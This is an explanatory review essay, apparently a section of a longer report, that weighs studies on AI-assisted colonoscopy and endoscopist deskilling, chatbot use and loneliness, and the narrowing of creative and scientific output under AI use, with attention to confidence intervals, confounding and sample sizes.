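Regular use of the software might also make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial called ACCEPT, so they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre because doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

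| Period and use of the software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is that the detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed this.

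The table could also affect how researchers interpret the earlier trials. A trial run only after the software's introduction would have compared a detection rate of 25.3% with the software to 22.4% without it. That would have suggested that the software helped, although the gap is small enough to be chance. But detection with the software was three points lower than the doctors' rate before its introduction, though that difference was not statistically significant either. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because regular use had weakened the doctors' unassisted work. Zhou replies that one would need to know whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used the software before.

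The loss of detection, like the gain, might not affect cancer. Doctors in Poland found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before they began using AI and 0.063 afterwards. But the study was too small to tell whether they had begun to miss many of the growths that matter most, because the confidence interval extends about 0.03 in either direction, roughly half the original figure.

### What else could explain the fall

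Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suspects that a heavier workload left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening appointments, the doctors may have been no busier.

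A change in the mix of patients is harder to dismiss. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for this. In Norwegian figures from the trial described below, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. A moderate shift towards patients with fewer polyps could therefore explain part of the fall in Poland even if the doctors worked as before.

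Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate fell to 22.4% among both female and male doctors, from 37.5% for the five women and 25.2% for the 14 men. The men's fall could be chance, and there is no obvious reason why the software should affect women so much more.

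The researchers also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If doctors hurried on days without the software, they may have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, but they could easily change a habit in that time. An eye-tracking experiment supports this explanation, since doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had the software. Someone used to waiting for the software's box to appear may search less actively without it.

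The difference between a lost skill and a lapsed habit matters to a hospital because the remedies differ. A reminder or a minimum inspection time might restore a habit within days, while a lost skill needs practice. Patients examined without AI would be equally badly off in either case.

The suspension of screening also affected Polish centres that had not bought the software, so a comparison with them would have helped. Without one, the study cannot show what caused the fall, but it is a reason to investigate further. Replying to critics including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the researchers themselves called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

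Some press coverage was more confident. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) wrote in June that the Polish study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". The article did not mention a larger Norwegian trial that had found no significant loss two weeks earlier.

### No significant change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, where he was senior author.

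The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp judged by eye to be 5 mm or larger, rather than using the adenoma detection rate.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while they had the software. Neither group's results after using it differed significantly from its results before, and among the experienced doctors, three did better afterwards and three did worse.

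It is unclear which doctors benefit most from the software. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a significant gain among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but none among less experienced doctors. The Norwegian experts may have made little use of the boxes. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found the sound disturbing, and suggest that experienced ones may have been reluctant to rely on the software. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it, and we can learn little from their results about doctors who do rely on it.

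### What the Norwegian result rules out

A trial that finds no significant change may still have missed a real one, and its confidence interval shows how large that change could be. For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed divided by the odds before. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

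Before they had the software, these doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies, so the odds were 0.283 / 0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a percentage, and 0.300 / 1.300 is about 23%. The same calculation with the upper end gives about 31%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of about two and a half.

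By the 3% rule, a fall of five points would mean about 16% more cancers after unassisted colonoscopies, although the rule may exaggerate the effect if the missed growths are mostly small. The trial makes a fall as large as Poland's six points unlikely for these doctors under Norwegian conditions, but the two results do not contradict each other. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps the trial's interval between 0.76 and 0.89. From a base of 28.3%, that overlap corresponds to a fall of roughly two to five points.

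This comparison is only approximate because the studies measured different things. The Polish rate counts adenomas of any size, which a laboratory has to identify. The Norwegian rate counts polyps of 5 mm or larger, including those that are not adenomas. If doctors who get used to the software become worse at spotting tiny adenomas, only the Polish rate would show it.

The studies also tested doctors at different times. Doctors in Poland worked without the software on some days but still used it on others, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the software. That would fit both results, but the results would also fit if a change in patients had caused the entire fall in detection in Poland.

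The result for less experienced doctors is even less certain. Their interval runs from 0.79 to 1.34, so their detection rate after removal could have been from 27% to 39%. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

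Researchers would need about 8,000 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a two-percentage-point fall reliably, according to Lehr's rule. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about 1,050 in each.

A longer Japanese study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one hospital, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in unassisted colonoscopies, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, although the researchers had matched the patients in the two groups. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers argue that the cancers were too large for the software to have made much difference, and that the groups probably differed in ways they had not measured. If so, those differences could also have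 distorted their finding about skill.

### Whether the lost skill would matter

Some lost skills stop being useful. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

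The same could happen in colonoscopy if the software is nearly always available. Suppose it raises detection by eight points when it is on, makes doctors six points worse when it is off, and is off for 1% of colonoscopies because of faults or cyberattacks. Detection would still rise by almost eight points overall. On these figures, a hospital that refused the software to protect its doctors' skill would be giving the harm too much weight.

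That calculation assumes that doctors do better with the software than they did before they had it. In Poland they did not, and trials that compare assisted and unassisted colonoscopies by the same doctors cannot show that they do. To learn whether the software helps, hospitals should compare current assisted results with unassisted results from before they introduced it, adjusting for changes in their patients.

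Doctors also need to recognise growths that the software handles poorly. The analysis of 28 trials that Zhang and colleagues describe found no significant improvement in detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors may look for the software's markings instead of searching for polyps themselves. Trainees who learn this way might never develop the skill that older colleagues risk losing, much as programmers who used AI learned less about the code they were writing. But the early evidence on trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better in their own colonoscopies, although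 the study included only six doctors.

### Regular checks and a ten-year trial

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular practice with the software off and track assisted and unassisted performance separately. These checks would show whether a loss persists, grows or disappears, which a single three-month comparison cannot. Hospitals would have to pool their results, because detecting a five-point fall in one doctor's rate would require about 1,200 unassisted colonoscopies by that doctor before the software arrived and another 1,200 afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues would prefer randomised crossover trials, in which every doctor works both with and without the software, in random order. Such trials would separate the software's effect from gradual changes in patients or experience.

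Researchers must follow patients for years to find out whether the software prevents cancer. Breast screening shows that they can measure more than detection rates. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared screening with and without AI to help read the scans. Screening with AI found more cancers, and the researchers then counted the cancers that appeared before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that AI did not cause many more missed cancers.

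ACCEPT, the trial that the Polish data came from, should do something similar for colonoscopy. University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* gives a target of about 220,000 people in Europe and Japan. The researchers will compare detection rates first, then bowel cancers and deaths after ten years, according to OmicsDI's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*. The target is about the right size to detect the fall from 0.82% to 0.71% that the computer model predicts, which by Lehr's rule takes about 100,000 people per group. Detecting the much smaller benefit that the model predicts after a stool test would take about 3.5 million per group.

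The first participant joined in November 2021, so nobody will complete ten years of follow-up before late 2031. By April 2024 the trial had 10,000 participants, less than 5% of its target, though the university said enrolment was accelerating. MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as still recruiting, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results on cancer. Hospitals will probably have replaced today's software several times before those results are published.

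Even ten years may be too short to show an effect on deaths. An earlier trial offered a screening colonoscopy to some of its 84,583 participants and no screening to the rest. HMP Global Learning Network's *Trial Finds Single Colonoscopy Lowers CRC Incidence but Not Mortality* reports that after 13 years, 1.46% of those offered a colonoscopy had developed bowel cancer, compared with 1.80% of the others, but deaths from the disease were not significantly lower. The trial tested colonoscopy itself, which should make a much larger difference than adding software to it, although only 42% of those invited attended.

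ACCEPT could also miss a loss of skill. The software is switched on for randomly chosen days, but the same doctors work with and without it. If using it makes them less attentive on the days it is off, more of the patients they see on those days will develop cancer, and the software will appear to prevent cancers that it partly caused. Because hospitals are joining the trial at different times, the researchers could check for this by comparing hospitals that have joined with those that have not, as a company could compare offices when it introduces a tool to one at a time. They would need each hospital's unassisted detection rate from before it joined.

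## Chatbots and loneliness: why studies of the same harm disagree

Some researchers have found that chatbots make people less lonely, and others have found that they make people lonelier or make no difference. Most of these results could be true at once, because the studies lasted from fifteen minutes to a year and compared chatbots with very different alternatives. Loneliness is also harder to study than missed polyps. It is a feeling of lacking company, which people can have even in a crowded house, so researchers have to ask them about it. And because lonely people have a reason to seek out chatbots, it is hard to tell whether using one made them lonelier.

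In a survey of six European countries that PsyPost describes, people who used chatbots socially reported more psychological distress than other people in all six countries, and more loneliness in four. We would expect this result whether chatbots made people lonely, lonely people turned to chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, led to both. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really the cause.

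### A trial in which people chose their own dose

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, for a total of nine groups.

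The abstracts of the March and October 2025 versions give different impressions of the results. In March, the researchers reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, though the advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. In October, they reported no significant effect of any assigned condition. In both, they reported that people who used the chatbot more fared worse.

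The March results on voice came from comparing people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who spends ten minutes a day typing to a plain chatbot may want company more than someone who spends ten minutes with the expressive voice. Comparing people with equal times therefore partly undoes the random assignment, so the October conclusion is safer.

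Neither version can show whether talking to ChatGPT affects loneliness, because everybody in the trial talked to it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Although the trial was randomised, it did not randomly assign how long people talked, so the finding about heavy users does not show that heavy use caused their loneliness. Participants averaged between one and 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this does not account for people who became lonelier during the month for some other reason. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. If he ends the month lonelier, he appears in the data as a heavy user who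 got worse, although the breakup caused his loneliness and the chatbot may have eased it.

The random assignment allows an indirect check of whether longer use causes loneliness. People given the expressive voice talked for nearly two minutes a day longer than those given text, so if extra minutes cause loneliness, they should have ended up a little lonelier. There was no significant difference, but a trial with about 330 people per type of chatbot could easily miss the effect of such a small change.

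### Which came first

Researchers can learn more about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, for example for company or for advice on a life decision (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Folk and Dunn tested whether changes in social chatbot use predicted changes in loneliness four months later, and whether changes in loneliness predicted changes in use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

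| Measure | Did feeling lonelier predict more chatbot use? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling lonelier? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Even the "yes" in the last column doesn't establish that chatbot use caused the loneliness. A woman whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel isolated in July, after her husband has moved out. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups and other major events and found that these did not predict more chatbot use, but a survey can easily miss slower troubles. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys, and the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against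 strong conclusions.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers found that people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were no worse off a year later. But intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and those who did had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots had displaced time with other people.

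These indirect links were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots took time away from friends or whether people with few friends to see kept using chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer that survey, and they may have fared differently than those who did.

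Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts instead of surveys in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified 3,451 users of the companion app Replika from phrases such as "my Replika", and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They then compared this change with that among similar Reddit users who discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. Replika users came to write more about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

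This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a personal crisis both led someone to try Replika and made them lonelier. The researchers paraphrase one post by a person who had been losing friends, was severely lonely and wondered whether Replika could help. That person's troubles began before they used the app and might have worsened without it. People may also write more openly about loneliness after they join a forum where others do.

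### Relief after fifteen minutes

Experiments that measure loneliness soon after a conversation tend to favour chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. A friendly and empathetic one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. People who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

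Some reports describe longer relief too. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes very lonely Chinese students who were less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to Replika. But the students may have reported less loneliness because they expected to feel better. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness fell. This could be regression to the mean if people joined when they were especially lonely.

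A chatbot can improve someone's mood without making them less lonely. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, divided 296 first-year university students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, another texted with a fellow student they didn't know, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a better mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Even so, Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did.

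The comparison between Sam and a stranger was not entirely fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Li and colleagues also did not find that Sam made anyone lonelier, so a student with nobody to text might reasonably use Sam to improve their mood.

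### Less appeal and more attachment

The UK government's AI Security Institute helped run a larger experiment on how people's feelings about a chatbot change over a month (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, 1,506 others had only one conversation.

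After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people who had the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

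A test of users' immediate reactions, like the one OpenAI ran for its April 2025 update, would have favoured the friendlier versions by nearly three times as much as a test a month later. People found the moderately friendly versions most appealing, but those versions also produced the most attachment. A company that chose the version with the best ratings would therefore tend to choose the one that users found hardest to give up.

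### Comparing chatbot users with people who don't use one

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

The researchers did find that people who saw Replika as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. However, the scale measured the size of the impact but not its direction, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped her friendships got the same score as someone who thought it had greatly harmed them. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see Replika as human, so this result is no better than a survey at showing cause.

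For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a far larger trial in France, with 12,365 adults according to Osmonbekov. Half had to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They also had more symptoms of depression and ate dinner alone more often.

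Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance or keep someone brooding, and so less inclined to call a friend. If so, a diary might do the same. The comparison group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of dwelling on one's life every day. A third group that kept a journal, as in Li and colleagues' study, would have helped to separate them.

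Both trials had people use chatbots more than they would have chosen to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Some gave it up for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

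Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on their mood or general well-being. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. Chatbots might therefore reduce human contact even for users who don't treat them as friends.

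This result is open to doubt because everyone knew which group they were in, and people who had given up AI may have expected their social lives to improve. Also, 86% of the two-week group finished the study, against 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. If the least lonely members of the one-day group dropped out, that group would have looked lonelier. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users, much as METR lost programmers who refused to work without AI.

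Sample size explains some of the disagreement between the trials. The last column of the table uses Lehr's rule, which somewhat understates these trials' ability to detect effects because the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers.

| Trial | Comparison | Result for loneliness | Effect it could reliably detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | No significant difference | 0.42 |
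| Li and colleagues | Chatbot or journal | No benefit from the chatbot | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 0.10 lower after two weeks | 0.23 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily AI conversations or life as usual | Higher with AI | 0.05 |

Even if chatbots raise loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have found no significant difference, as they did, so their result doesn't contradict the French one. This also means a significant result in the French trial could reflect quite a small harm.

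Together, the trials make it likely that talking with a chatbot improves people's mood for a while, but that weeks of regular use do not make most people less lonely and may make them slightly lonelier. The case for harm is strongest where Fréget and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues agree, because trials that add AI and trials that remove it are open to different errors. But no trial of either kind has lasted a year. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after people were free to use AI again, so the effect of a short break may not be a good guide to that of long use.

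### More than a million users in distress

These trials cannot detect rare, severe harm. In October 2025, when OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users, it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of acute distress in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Number of people | Expected number among 981 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.7 |
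| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |

The same person may appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show how many people are affected in a year, because the million people counted one week might or might not be the same as those counted the next. The last column shows why a trial the size of MIT and OpenAI's can provide almost no evidence about psychosis. Even in the French trial, where about 6,200 people talked to AI, only four users would be expected to show possible signs of psychosis in a week.

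OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide before chatbots existed, and any product with 800 million users will have many such people among them. Suppose that 1% of adults plan suicide each year, each for about five weeks. Then about 0.1% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, even without ChatGPT. Some of those who use ChatGPT would tell it about their plans. To know whether 0.15% is high, we would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, measured in the same way.

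That is difficult because OpenAI counts what people write to ChatGPT, so it has no such data on non-users. People might also tell a more sympathetic chatbot about more suicidal plans because they trust it, even if it makes them safer. OpenAI itself warned that small errors matter a great deal when the condition is rare. If its method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to a row of the table.

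The missing comparison also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it caused or worsened 1% of the cases of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people in one week.

OpenAI could learn more by applying the same method in an A/B test of a new version, like the experiments it ran before its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% would take about 1.1 million people per group, which OpenAI could easily manage but a university could not. OpenAI would also need to check on some users outside the chat, because a version that discouraged people from mentioning suicide would appear to prevent it.

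## AI in research and writing: individual gains and a narrower shared output

A large and long enough loneliness trial could detect any harm to its participants, but not a harm that exists only in the combined work of many people. Suppose a thousand students ask the same chatbot for a story idea, and two hundred write about a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each may have a better story than she would have written alone, and anyone who reads only one of these stories may enjoy it. The loss of variety, which researchers call homogenisation, is visible only when someone compares the stories.

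### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured both the gain and the loss. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, or to have the option of asking for up to five. Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had been offered AI, rated the stories for novelty and "usefulness", which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book.

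Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored each story from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the average of the other stories in its group. The table shows the differences from writers who worked alone.

| Access to AI ideas | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories |
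|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

The 0.87-point increase is about a tenth of the range of scores for stories written without AI, which spanned only 8.1 points. The raters judged each story on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who read a whole collection would notice the difference or mind it.

The benefit went mainly to writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. Access to five AI-generated ideas made their stories 10.7% more novel, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but writers collectively produce a narrower range of stories.

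This harm is diffuse but not delayed, and it is easy to detect. Doshi and Hauser needed only about 100 writers per group and one short session. A company that tests a writing assistant already has the texts it would need to check for it. But if the company scores the test by users' ratings, it will see only the benefit, even if it recruits more users or runs the test for a year.

### Variety depends on how people use the model

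Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as GPT-4's essays did. GPT-4 wrote those essays itself, so they are weaker evidence about people who only take ideas from it. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites more direct evidence that each person's ideas were as varied with a language model's help as without it, but that different people's ideas were more alike. A researcher who checked each person's ideas separately would have missed this loss of variety.

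Experimental evidence suggests that the loss of variety is avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extends Doshi and Hauser's study, describes an experiment in which a model wrote 300 plots as ten different characters. Writers who received these plots produced stories as varied as those of people without AI. The loss may therefore come from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions, which a company could change much more easily than it could restore a lost skill.

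The second, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), followed networks of storytellers over repeated rounds. Stories from AI-only networks were the most varied at first but became less so. Stories from mixed networks of people and AI started out about as varied as those from human-only networks and ended up the most varied. Doshi and Hauser's writers worked for a single round, and such a short trial may exaggerate the harm that occurs when people keep reading and reworking one another's stories.

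*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) objects that most earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of model, task and users. That is a fair criticism of both the alarming and the reassuring results.

### What counted as AI in 41 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of the problem. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

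The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and it agreed well with human experts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. "AI" here mostly means methods other than chatbots. Many of the papers used decades-old methods, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and even principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising data. A biologist who had ChatGPT draft her paper in 2024 and did not mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user. Only 4.8 million of all the papers studied date from 2023 or later. The results for those years point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

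The gains for individual scientists are probably much smaller than the headline figures. The researchers count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of counting as a user, compared with about 10% for a scientist with ten. Users would therefore look far more productive even if AI made no difference.

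Hao and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year with others who had done equally well until then but never used it. By their tenth year, the users had 24% more citations and had published 10% more papers. Even these figures may be too high, since people who stop publishing early are unlikely ever to produce an AI paper. Confounding can inflate the measured benefits of AI as easily as it can inflate the feared harms.

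### How to measure the range of a science

To measure topics, the researchers used an embedding model made for scientific papers, which gives each paper a position in a space with 768 dimensions. Papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the average position, c, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

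Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and KE stands for "knowledge extent". They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Since KE depends on one outlying paper in each sample, they also measured how evenly papers were spread over topics, and AI papers were more concentrated.

Hao and colleagues' measurement does not establish their claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. They compared AI papers with other papers, and any papers that share a method probably have more in common than papers in general. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, might also cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. The researchers compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations, and the same comparison for topic range would show whether AI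 is unusual.

A fair comparison needs equal samples, because the far more numerous conventional papers would otherwise almost certainly cover more ground. But equal samples also remove the effect of volume. If AI lets a laboratory write three papers instead of one, the three together may cover more topics than the one, even if they are more similar to one another than three conventional papers would be.

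A likely reason for the concentration is that AI needs data. Scientists used it most in topics where papers often mention data, and the correlation between AI use and mentions of data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's popularity and funders' priorities made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions for which data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Their worry is reasonable, but they did not track whether individual scientists had abandoned such questions.

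Hao and colleagues' other main result is that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same conventional paper. They measure the share of possible citations that occur, so if five papers cite the same original and make four of the ten possible citations among themselves, the share is 40%. They describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. A less worrying explanation is that useful tools attract users from unrelated fields. A malaria researcher and a plant breeder may both cite the same program for predicting protein structures and have no reason to read each other's work. The study's data give this explanation some support, since papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a conventional one.

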